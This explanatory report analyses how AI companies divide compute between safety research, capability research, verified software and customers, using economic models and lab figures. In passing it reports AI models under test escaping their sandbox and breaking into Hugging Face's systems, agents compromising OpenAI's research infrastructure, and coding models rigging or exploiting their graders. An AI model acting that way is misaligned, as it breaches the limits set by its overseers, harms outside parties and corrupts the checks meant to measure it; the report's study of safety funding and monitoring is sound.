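# How compute is divided between AI safety research, capability research and software work once AI agents exist

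## What is being divided, and what changes once AI agents can do the work?

Compute is processing capacity on the specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. It is usually measured in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour), though a share of a company's total is often more informative. Companies that build the most capable models must decide how much compute to spend on making those models stronger, how much on making them less likely to cause harm, and how much on serving paying customers. For years this mainly meant deciding how many experiments to run and how many questions to answer. Now that AI models can write software and run experiments with little supervision, the decision also affects how much labour each area gets, because AI agents running on the same chips do some of the work.

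Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates OpenAI's chip stock at about 1.7 million "H100-equivalents", a unit that measures every chip against Nvidia's standard H100. This stock provides roughly 41 million chip-hours a day.

### The basic terms

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers so that it performs better. In reinforcement learning, one common form, the model might attempt thousands of programming problems while a grader scores each attempt, and training then makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. Inference means running a model after training. External inference serves customers, as when ChatGPT answers a message, while internal inference serves the company's own work, as when an OpenAI researcher has a model fix a bug in an experiment.

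An AI agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and little human direction. Fortune (2026) distinguishes agents, which reason, plan and act toward a goal someone has set, from chatbots, which only respond to prompts. In a typical case, an agent receives a bug report for a public software project, reads the code, calls tools, edits files and continues for up to 200 turns. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) uses recordings of this kind of work to test chips.

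Capability research makes models able to do more. It includes training, experiments and producing training data. In a typical experiment, researchers train two small models on different mixtures of text to see which becomes the better programmer. Safety research makes AI systems less likely to cause harm, for instance by building a monitor that reads an agent's actions and flags attempts to get around a restriction. Alignment research is the part of safety research that aims to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. One example is changing the training process so that a coding model stops rigging the tests that grade it.

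These categories differ in purpose, which can't be identified from the chips alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that after agents compromised the company's research infrastructure in July 2026, most of the reinforcement learning on its Astra models between July 20 and August 6, measured by chip allocation, went to testing safety and security improvements. Those runs would have looked much like capability research to anyone who could see only the hardware.

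### Four uses for the same chip-hour

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of a leading AI company, Gan (2026) divides compute among customers, capability research and safety research, and points out that all three compete for the same chips. Agents make verified software worth treating as a fourth use. Formal verification means producing a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, a precise written statement of what the program must and must not do. For example, one could prove that a routine for unpacking compressed files never writes outside the memory set aside for it.

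A chip-hour can go toward stronger models, safer models, verified software or paid work for customers. Much of the paid work is coding, and Artificial Analysis treats coding agents as the dominant AI workload of 2026. These uses overlap somewhat, since a company could sell verification to a customer, or verify its own security software and count the effort as safety work. It still makes sense to count verification separately, because an agent can't write new code while it is proving old code correct.

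How compute is divided matters mainly because chips are scarce. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the words and word fragments that models read and write, is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them grows about 3.4-fold. The demand estimate relies on rough proxies, such as the number of tokens Google processes, which mix large models with small ones. Still, chip time would remain scarce unless the estimated gap is badly wrong.

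Chips also move between uses quickly. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI placed new security restrictions on its Astra model, and in the following week the chips allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2 percent. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up about 85 percent of the loss. This was one week at one company, and OpenAI did not break down the displaced work into safety and capability. Still, it suggests that compute barred from one use is soon put to another, so any rule that takes chips away from one use also has to account for where they go next.

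### From chips to working hours

Research on AI used to need two inputs, chips and people, and the people were often harder to get. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes the work as a chain in which someone comes up with ideas and ranks them, designs experiments (largely by writing code and assembling data), runs them, and analyses the results. Chips ran the experiments, and people did nearly everything else. Giving more chips to a safety team of ten therefore let it run bigger experiments, but a company that wanted the work of twenty people had to find ten more researchers.

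Agents loosen that constraint. Chan and colleagues note that copies of an automated researcher can run in parallel as long as there is compute for them. The copies can also work around the clock. Whoever allocates compute therefore also decides how much labor each kind of work gets.

The change is recent, according to OpenAI's figures. Before June 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than the human staff worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, this spending was recently doubling about every month.

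A worked example gives the exchange rate between chips and hours. Suppose a company sets aside 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for one week. The conversion rests on these assumptions:

- The chips run for all 168 hours of the week and do nothing except serve agents.
- The agents use DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download.
- Each chip serves 57.5 agents at once. Wccftech, in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, reports this figure from the Artificial Analysis benchmark.
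- Each agent writes at about 20 tokens per second or faster, the slowest service level the benchmark accepts for this model, and works without a break. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* every simulated agent stays active for the whole test, with a median wait of about one second after each tool call.
- A full-time employee works 40 hours a week, and an agent's hour counts the same as a person's.

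The weekly budget is 1,000 chips × 168 hours = 168,000 chip-hours. At 57.5 agent-hours per chip-hour, that gives 9.66 million agent-hours, which is what about 241,500 employees would work in a 40-hour week.

The choice of model matters more than anything else on the list. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, make a similar calculation for all the AI chips that projected supplies of memory would allow from 2025 through 2027. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, those chips could match the working hours of 8 billion full-time workers. With today's most capable models the figure drops to between 140 million and 700 million, which is 11 to 57 times lower. Applying the same ratios to the 1,000 chips gives a rough second column:

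| 1,000 GB300 chips for one week | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Agents per chip | 57.5 | about 1 to 5 |
| Agent-hours | 9.66 million | about 0.17 to 0.85 million |
| Equivalent full-time employees, by hours | about 241,500 | about 4,200 to 21,000 |

The number of agents also depends on the chip. Wccftech reports 1.4 agents per chip on Nvidia's older H200, compared with 57.5 on the GB300. Some of that gap may be due to tuning, since Nvidia submitted the GB300 configuration while Artificial Analysis built the one for the H200. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), Li reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while compute grew 2.6-fold, so a given amount of compute ran nearly 1.8 times as many agents as a year before.

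A separate check is to compare the hourly cost of agents and engineers. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reports that the creator of the agent software OpenClaw ran up a bill of $1.3 million in one month for 100 coding agents, which is about $13,000 each, or about $3,000 each after optimisation. If those agents ran nonstop, each cost around $18 an hour, or $4 after optimisation. Epoch AI uses $50 to $100 an hour for a software engineer's pay.

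The amount of work done in those hours is far less certain than the hours themselves, and an earlier Epoch AI estimate from October 2025 shows how wide the range can be. OpenAI's GPT-5 was then producing roughly 19 trillion tokens a day. If a person "processes" about 240,000 tokens in a working day, a figure based on the speed of human thought, that output equals 80 million workers. Epoch AI also made an estimate from the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks that take a person a known time, and got 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Its combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, and covered only the tasks the model could do.

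There are other reasons to discount the table. A thousand agents working on one problem may get in each other's way or repeat each other's mistakes, and Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that running many agents in parallel will bring dramatic gains in capability. The example also leaves no chips for the experiments the agents would design. A real research team has to split its compute between running agents and running their experiments, and how well one can substitute for the other depends on how research is produced.

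In September 2026, OpenAI reported that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that handles well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. That puts research somewhere between the two extremes that RAND, a policy research organisation, uses in its economic scenarios: a "Tool World" where AI only assists people and an "Agent World" where it can fully replace them.

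### The rule for an efficient split

Economics has a standard rule for dividing a scarce resource: the last unit spent on each use should return equal value. Write c₁, c₂, c₃ and c₄ for the chip-hours that go to the four uses, C for the total, and Vᵢ(cᵢ) for the value of what use i produces. The best split maximises

V₁(c₁) + V₂(c₂) + V₃(c₃) + V₄(c₄), subject to c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄ = C.

If each use has diminishing returns, then at the best split Vᵢ′(cᵢ) = λ for every use that receives compute, where Vᵢ′ is the value one more chip-hour would add in that use and λ is the same for all of them. For example, if one more chip-hour adds $3 of value in safety research and only $2 in capability research, moving a chip-hour from capability to safety gains about $1. Further moves keep adding value until diminishing returns close the gap. A use gets no compute if its first chip-hour is worth less than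 λ.

The rule concerns the value of the last unit of compute, but people often argue from the total value. Preventing a catastrophe may be worth more than everything a company sells, but extra chips for safety research could still achieve little if researchers have run out of useful experiments. Nor does a small safety share of compute prove neglect, since that depends on what the next chip-hour would achieve.

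That is hard to know, partly because the uses affect each other. A stronger AI model is a better safety researcher but may also be more dangerous. In Gan's model, safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that makes every later AI system less dangerous, so a chip-hour used for it this month has benefits for years. The rule still holds if V′ includes all these present and future effects, but nobody can calculate V′ from a company's accounts.

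Even a company that could measure everything might divide its compute differently from how society would, because the two value the same results differently. A company earns revenue from customers, and stronger models attract them. If its safety research makes a disaster less likely, most of the people who benefit pay it nothing. Many people who rely on software that someone else has verified also pay nothing for the verification. Economists call such effects on outsiders externalities.

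A toy calculation with two uses of compute and invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose the value of each use is a weight times the square root of its compute, a form with diminishing returns that Gan also uses for customer services. The marginal values are then equal when compute is divided in proportion to the squares of the weights. A company that gives capability research a weight of 3 and safety research a weight of 1 puts 90 percent of this compute into capability and 10 percent into safety. If society values the safety results twice as highly as the company does and agrees about everything else, its weights are 3 and 2, and the safety share should be 4/13, or about 31 percent. The error can also run the other way, because customers often get more value from a service than they pay for, and a company that counts only its revenue will undervalue that use as well.

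## How do AI companies divide their compute now?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used about 6 percent of its AI R&D compute for safety work in the week of July 13–20, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released on September 17, 2026. That is lower than the 10 percent of research compute that the invented company in the toy calculation put into safety. R&D compute is what a company uses for research and model development, so Anthropic's figure leaves out the chips that serve customers.

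The evidence for other companies comes mostly from press reports and outside estimates. The percentages are easy to confuse because they are shares of different totals.

### Anthropic's week in July

Anthropic's release covered how much of its AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company allocates compute. Anthropic reported that safety accounted for about 6 percent of all R&D compute and about 12 percent of the compute used in AI-driven R&D.

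The 12 percent figure is safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven work, the research that AI does itself. That is about twice safety's share of Anthropic's research compute overall. Some of the press misread the figure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) presents it as the AI-driven share of all R&D compute.

The two shares also limit how large the AI-driven part can be. Write a for the fraction of R&D compute that goes to AI-driven work, and s for the safety share of everything else. Then

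0.12a + s(1 − a) = 0.06.

Since s can't be negative, a can't be more than about one half. And if a is above zero, s must be below 6 percent. According to the same release, Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That share of work may not match the share of compute. If it does, a guess for s is (0.06 − 0.12 × 0.26) / 0.74, or about 3.9 percent.

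Large training runs use many chips and count as capability research. If people still launch most of those runs, capability research will make up a large share of human-led compute, however the researchers spend their time. A higher safety share in agent-led work therefore doesn't show that agents are better suited to safety research.

The biggest caveat to the 6 percent figure is probably that Anthropic counted mixed-purpose work as capability. Suppose a team fixes a grader that a coding model had learned to exploit. The model then cheats less and also writes better code, so Anthropic would count the compute as capability research. If a tenth of the compute labelled as capability had a mixed purpose, counting it all as safety would raise the safety share from 6 to about 15 percent.

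Counting this way makes sense, though, because a company facing a limit on capability research would have an incentive to relabel its experiments. Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition for such limits in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, and they too would rather count harmless work as capability than let capability work escape the count. Six percent is probably too low an estimate of the compute that does safety some good, but it is a more reasonable estimate of the compute that went only to safety research.

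Anthropic also left out safeguard classifiers, the models that screen customers' requests and the answers to them for misuse. The compute they use grows with the number of questions customers ask. Leaving them out makes sense in a measure of research, but it means the 6 percent figure doesn't include all the compute Anthropic uses for safety.

A single week is also a small sample. The number of chips OpenAI allocated to one class of training fell by more than half within a week in August, and one large safety experiment starting or ending could change Anthropic's number a lot. Anthropic also labeled its own work, and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) points out that the labels were "best-effort". Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures and expects them to change if AI companies coordinate on slowing down.

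A company's division of compute doesn't show how its researchers divide their time. A researcher who spends a week reading an agent's transcripts for signs of deception uses almost no chip time, while a colleague who tests a new training method may use thousands of chips overnight. Safety could therefore have a much larger share of Anthropic's researchers than of its compute. This gap should narrow as agents take over more of the labour, because agents use chips even when reading transcripts.

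### How much goes to research and how much to customers

Converting 6 percent of R&D compute into a share of all compute requires knowing how much compute goes to R&D. Gan collects several estimates by Epoch AI. They put R&D at about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. For Anthropic, the estimate was about 60 percent in 2025.

OpenAI's research compute almost certainly rose a lot from 2024 to 2025, even though customers took a bigger share of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the company's stock of chips at the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. Multiplying each year-end stock by that year's R&D share gives the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s for research in 2024 and 850,000 in 2025. This calculation is crude because the stock grew throughout each year.

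The evidence for Anthropic is better because the company has filed to sell shares to the public. Gan uses the financial statements in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on October 26, to calculate that serving paying customers took at most 38 percent of the company's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. At least 62 percent and then 73 percent went to other uses, and the second figure is the one Gan reports for one leading lab. The prospectus is preliminary, so Anthropic may still change its contents.

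"Elsewhere" includes free use of Claude and Anthropic's own internal use as well as research, so the R&D share could be well below 73 percent. It could also be higher, because paying customers received at most 27 percent. The accounts don't give the actual share. In the filing, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it assesses "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every workload and its chip-hours, which would make the R&D share much clearer.

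EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first six months of the year and had revenue of $16.286 billion. If Gan's ceiling applies to the whole expense, Anthropic spent at most $2.4 billion on compute for paying customers and at least $6.5 billion on everything else. On that assumption, revenue averaged at least $6.70 per dollar of compute for paying customers, though an additional dollar of that compute would probably bring in less.

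If R&D takes between 60 and 73 percent of Anthropic's compute, and safety takes 6 percent of R&D compute, then safety takes roughly 3.6 to 4.4 percent of the total. That share of the compute expense for the first half of 2026 is between $320 million and $390 million. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it combines data from a week in July with accounts that end on June 30 and treats dollars and chip-hours as interchangeable.

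The choice of denominator can also make a model look closer to reality than it is. Gan's model starts with 5 percent of all compute going to safety research, 50 percent to capability research and 45 percent to customers. The 6 percent that Anthropic reported is a share of R&D compute only. The comparable figure in Gan's model is 5/55, or about 9 percent, which is about one and a half times Anthropic's.

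Even a constant percentage of compute spending would buy rapidly growing amounts of safety research, because total spending is growing rapidly. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's bill for chips and data centres at almost $10 billion for July through September 2026, more than for the first two quarters of the year combined. The bill for all of 2023 was $433 million.

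### OpenAI's 20 percent

*OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026) reports a much higher figure for OpenAI. The company's new monitoring system for its riskiest work adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it covers. OpenAI introduced the system in August 2026, after models under test escaped their sandbox in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts code and AI models. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the monitoring.

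So the 20 percent is a surcharge on part of OpenAI's work. If a training run needs 100 chip-hours, monitoring it takes another 20, and monitoring makes up 20/120 of the combined bill, or about 17 percent. How much that is of OpenAI's whole budget depends on how much work the system covers. If the covered work would otherwise take a quarter of the company's compute, monitoring adds 5 chip-hours for every 100, which is 4.8 percent of the new total. If it would take a twentieth, monitoring comes to about 1 percent. (OpenAI's 2023 pledge to superintelligence alignment was also 20 percent, but of the compute it had secured by that date.)

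The surcharge and Anthropic's 6 percent also cover different things, so comparing them can't show how the two companies rank. The surcharge covers running a monitor, which is part of operating safety measures, like running the safeguard classifiers that Anthropic excluded. Most of what Anthropic counted was presumably research.

These shares leave out some safety costs, such as those of delaying training or a release. Constantin also reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. Anthropic states in its filing that it has delayed releases so that safety measures could keep up with capabilities. A delay may cost a company more than the experiments it runs in the meantime, but if the company uses the freed chips for other work, its compute accounts record no safety spending for the delay.

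### The labs and the world total

At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had an estimated 20 to 30 percent of the world's operational AI compute, and OpenAI alone had 10 to 15 percent. Chipmakers had by then sold AI chips equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s. Epoch AI assumes that chips start running three to six months after they are sold, which means the equivalent of about 12 to 16 million H100s were in use.

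The share of compute that goes to AI labs is harder to estimate at Google and Meta. Together the two companies own about a third of the world's AI compute, but much of it runs their recommendation systems or, in Google's case, serves outside cloud customers. Epoch AI's first guess is that their AI labs get about half of the two companies' compute. The five labs combined would then have less than half of the world total. Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual data, and they leave out most of the chips that cloud companies such as Microsoft use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Including those chips might add 5 percentage points to the five labs' combined share.

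Safety research uses a tiny share of this total. Anthropic probably had the equivalent of at least 1 million H100s at the end of 2025. If about 4 percent of that went to safety research, that is 40,000 chips, or about a quarter of one percent of the 16 million in operation. Even if all five labs matched Anthropic's 6 percent, had half of the world's compute and put three quarters of it into R&D, safety research would get only 2.25 percent of the world total. Academics and smaller companies also do safety research, so the true figure could be somewhat higher, but they mostly work with far fewer chips.

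AI labs' share of the world's compute is growing. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for the world in 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, if these growth rates continued, two companies that together start with 20 percent of the world's compute would have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. Epoch AI doubts that the labs can keep quadrupling their compute once they can no longer increase their share, because the whole industry would then have to grow as fast. Still, a few companies are likely to decide how a growing share of the world's chips is used.

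### Why counting papers gives the wrong answer

Little data exists on how companies divide their compute, and the fraction of their publications that are about safety is an unreliable substitute, because companies don't publish a random sample of their research. They have reason to keep a method secret if it makes the next model stronger, while a safety result improves a company's reputation and often reveals little to competitors.

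Suppose a lab finishes 100 projects in a year, 10 on safety and 90 on capability, and publishes eight of the safety projects and nine of the capability projects. Safety then accounts for 8 of its 17 papers, or 47 percent, nearly five times its true share of the projects. If the lab becomes more secretive about capabilities and publishes only four capability projects the next year, safety's share of the papers rises to 67 percent, even if the research and the number of safety papers stay the same.

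Paper counts can also understate safety's share of a company's work. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work that has little to do with its main language models, which makes safety look like a smaller part of the total. Anthropic puts many of its safety results on a separate alignment website, so a count based on its main research page will miss them. Every paper also counts the same, whether it took one person a month on a handful of chips or a large team a year on thousands. A paper count may help track what a company chooses to publish, but it is close to useless for estimating how the company uses its chips.

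### The figures and their denominators

| Figure | What it is a share of | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work: about 6% | Anthropic's AI R&D compute | July 13–20, 2026 | Anthropic |
| Safety work: about 12% | Compute used in Anthropic's AI-driven R&D | July 13–20, 2026 | Anthropic |
| Work that Claude "leads": 26% | Anthropic's AI R&D work | Published September 2026 | Campbell |
| Safety monitoring: about 20% extra | Compute cost of the work that OpenAI's monitoring covers | August 2026 | Constantin |
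| R&D: about 75%, then about 50% | OpenAI's compute spending | 2024, then 2025 | Gan |
| R&D: about 60% | Anthropic's compute spending | 2025 | Gan |
| Everything except paying customers: at least 62%, then at least 73% | Anthropic's compute spending | 2025, then first half of 2026 | Gan |
| OpenAI: 10–15% | World's operational AI compute | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI: 20–30% | World's operational AI compute | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |
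| Five leading labs: under 50% | World's operational AI compute | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |

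## What does extra compute buy in safety research and in capability research?

How much a research team gains from one more chip depends on how well agents and the experiments they design can replace each other. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. The estimates so far come from capability research, so applying them to safety research takes some guesswork.

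### Labour and experiments

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard form in which the elasticity of substitution is constant (CES):

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

- F is the research effort that the inputs produce together.
- K is research compute, meaning the chips that run experiments.
- L is labour, which includes people and any AI agents that can do their work.
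- γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution. If researchers' pay rises by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a lab that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour by about σ percent.

When σ is above 1, labour and compute are good substitutes. A lab short of chips can have its researchers choose experiments more carefully, or design smaller ones that give the same answer. When σ is below 1, they are poor substitutes, and a lab that keeps adding researchers without adding chips mostly accumulates untested ideas.

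At σ = 1 the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas form, F = K^γ × L^(1−γ), so 1 percent more labour always raises research effort by (1 − γ) percent. A cost-minimising lab spends a fraction γ of its budget on K and the remaining 1 − γ on L.

The elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, σ, matters a lot once labour becomes cheap. Suppose a lab has one unit of each input and the weight on compute, γ, is 0.45. Under Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1), a hundred times as much labour with the same chips raises research effort 12.6-fold. With σ = 0.5, no amount of labour can raise it more than about 2.2-fold.

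Adding research effort speeds up progress less than proportionally. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the quality of a lab's algorithms, A, improves at the rate θ × A^φ × F^λ, where F is research effort and θ is a scaling constant. If φ is below 1, each proportional improvement is harder to find than the one before. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ were 0.7, for example, doubling research effort would speed up progress by 62 percent.

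Whitfill and Wu built the model to ask whether AI could improve itself explosively on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is below 1, this requires φ to be above 1, meaning that ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider that fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, φ + λ only has to exceed 1.

### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices, using 27 observations that each cover one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, and the labs used much more of it per employee. This gave an estimate of 2.58, which would make compute and labour very good substitutes.

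They then repeated the analysis with a different measure of compute. Frontier models kept getting bigger, and experiments may have to get bigger too if they are to be informative about a lab's next model. So instead of raw computation, they counted how many near-frontier experiments a lab could run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute, times a factor for how well small experiments predict large ones. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

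The two answers differ because, relative to researchers' wages, computation became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. If the price of a calculation halves but a frontier-scale run needs ten times as many calculations, the run costs five times as much.

These estimates are hard to choose between because the data are thin. The labs don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This fixes the number of frontier experiments by assumption. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, which may push that estimate toward zero. Whitfill and Wu warn that it "could be badly wrong". The estimate of 2.58 is less affected, but if it described research correctly, controlling for training compute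 shouldn't have changed it.

The data also stop in 2024, before agents did much of the work. The elasticity of 0.61 in Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, doesn't answer the question either. It describes how well one research task can replace another, and the model leaves out experiment compute.

In the absence of good estimates, people have mostly relied on judgement. Ryan Greenblatt proposes a Cobb-Douglas form in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

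research progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Greenblatt's exponents are a guess, and he also finds 0.7 and 0.3, or the reverse, somewhat plausible. He trusts the formula only for increases of less than about thirtyfold. "Labour" here means everyone working faster at everything, which is worth more than having extra colleagues.

By this formula, researchers who work four times as fast make about 2.15 times as much research progress (the alternative exponents give 1.5 to 2.6). Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of overall AI progress to such research and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast.

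### How much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI?

The best test of these formulas so far comes from staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. As Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

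Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowered the ratio to 1.4. The 80 percent figure is much less certain than these numbers, since METR called it a guess. Outsiders can't check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

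If AI did double the pace of AI progress, it must have raised labour by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Training compute kept growing at about its old pace, so algorithms must have improved perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour must have risen by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the increase in labour is now about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold.

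This calculation assumes that experiment compute stayed on its old path. Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) argues that it wouldn't have. Suppose AI makes researchers u times as productive. Under Greenblatt's formula, research speeds up by a factor of u^0.55 if experiment compute stays the same. But researchers with more ideas can use more chips to test them, and if chips are available at a constant price, the lab's best choice is to raise experiment compute by a factor of u as well. Research then speeds up by a factor of u^0.55 × u^0.45 = u. For u = 4, research becomes 4 times as fast, compared with 2.1 times with the same experiment compute.

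On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55 percent of this gain and compute 45 percent. If METR's 80 percent is split in the same proportions, AI accounts for 44 percent of the acceleration and extra experiment compute for 36 percent, with the other 20 percent unexplained. METR's point about training compute doesn't address this, because the chips used to test ideas are separate from the ones used to train the final model.

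Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, lists Tadepalli's caveats:

- **Price.** Experiment compute probably gets more expensive as a lab uses more of it, since the lab has to buy chips or take them from training and customers. For AI's part to reach 80 percent, the marginal cost would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling.
- **Substitution.** If labour and compute are poor substitutes, AI deserves more of the credit, though still under 75 percent even with a fourfold uplift.
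- **Delay.** Anthropic may not have moved its chips quickly enough. If compute rises only by u^c, AI's fraction of the joint gain is 0.55/(0.55 + 0.45c), which reaches 80 percent when c is about 0.31. Anthropic would have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year, which Tadepalli finds very hard to believe.
- **Exponents.** A split of 90 to 10 in favour of labour would rescue METR's figure. But labs appear to spend less on research staff than on R&D compute, which points to a labour exponent below 0.55.

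Steady growth in experiment compute can't explain an acceleration, so Tadepalli's argument also requires the growth itself to have sped up. As a rough check, the compute bills reported by Josh You of Epoch AI and in Anthropic's accounts imply growth of about fourfold a year up to early 2026, and a rate of about eightfold a year between the first half and the third quarter. This speed-up fits the argument, but it came late in the period METR studied, and much of the new compute may have been used to serve customers rather than run experiments.

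Part of the disagreement is about whether to attribute the gain from extra experiments to AI or to compute. METR may have credited AI because Anthropic would have had little reason to run those experiments without it, and Tadepalli allows for this reading. The distinction still matters when reallocating chips. If extra experiment compute produced close to half of the gain, taking chips away from capability experiments would slow capability research considerably, even with excellent agents. Anthropic's researchers would also have needed a smaller uplift than Cotra calculates, perhaps two- to threefold before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find.

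Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is alarmed partly because METR also found no sign yet of a bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns. This might mean that labour replaces experiments well, or equally, as Tadepalli reads it, that Anthropic could get more chips whenever it needed them for experiments.

### What happens when agents become ten times cheaper

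Suppose a capability research team and a safety research team each have a fixed number of chips to divide between agents and experiments. Under a Cobb-Douglas production function with Greenblatt's exponents, the capability team does best when it uses 55 percent of its chips for agents and 45 percent for experiments.

We assume a labour exponent of 0.8 for the safety team, so it puts 80 percent of its chips into agents. No measurements support this number. The idea is that much safety work consists of reading transcripts, looking for flaws in a monitor or working out what to test, which takes a lot of thought and little experiment time.

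Now suppose each chip can supply ten times as much agent labour, perhaps because a smaller model can do the same work. Neither team changes its split, so each gets ten times as much agent labour as before. Output rises about 3.5-fold (10^0.55) in capability research and about 6.3-fold (10^0.8) in safety research.

If agents and experiments are poor substitutes, both gains shrink. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, uses a formula for researchers who divide their time between coding and other work, and it works just as well for chips. If agents start with a fraction β of the budget and become g times cheaper, output rises by the factor

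U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)).

With g = 10 and the same starting splits, it gives these results:

| Elasticity σ | Capability output (β = 0.55) | Safety output (β = 0.8) | Safety gain ÷ capability gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 2.0× | 3.6× | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.6× | 4.9× | 1.9 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.5× | 6.3× | 1.8 |
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate) | 6.9× | 8.7× | 1.3 |

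With σ = 0.5, both teams run short of experiments when agents need less compute, so they move chips from agents to experiments. The agents' share of the budget drops from 55 to 28 percent in capability research and from 80 to 56 percent in safety research. Even if agents needed no compute, output could rise at most 4.9-fold in capability research and 25-fold in safety research. The limit is higher for safety because experiments took up a smaller share of its budget to begin with.

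Safety's advantage changes little with σ as long as σ is no higher than 1, but it depends much more on the exponents. If capability research had a labour exponent of 0.7, which Greenblatt thinks is possible, capability output would rise fivefold and safety's advantage would drop from 1.8 to 1.26. If safety and capability research had the same exponent, safety would have no advantage.

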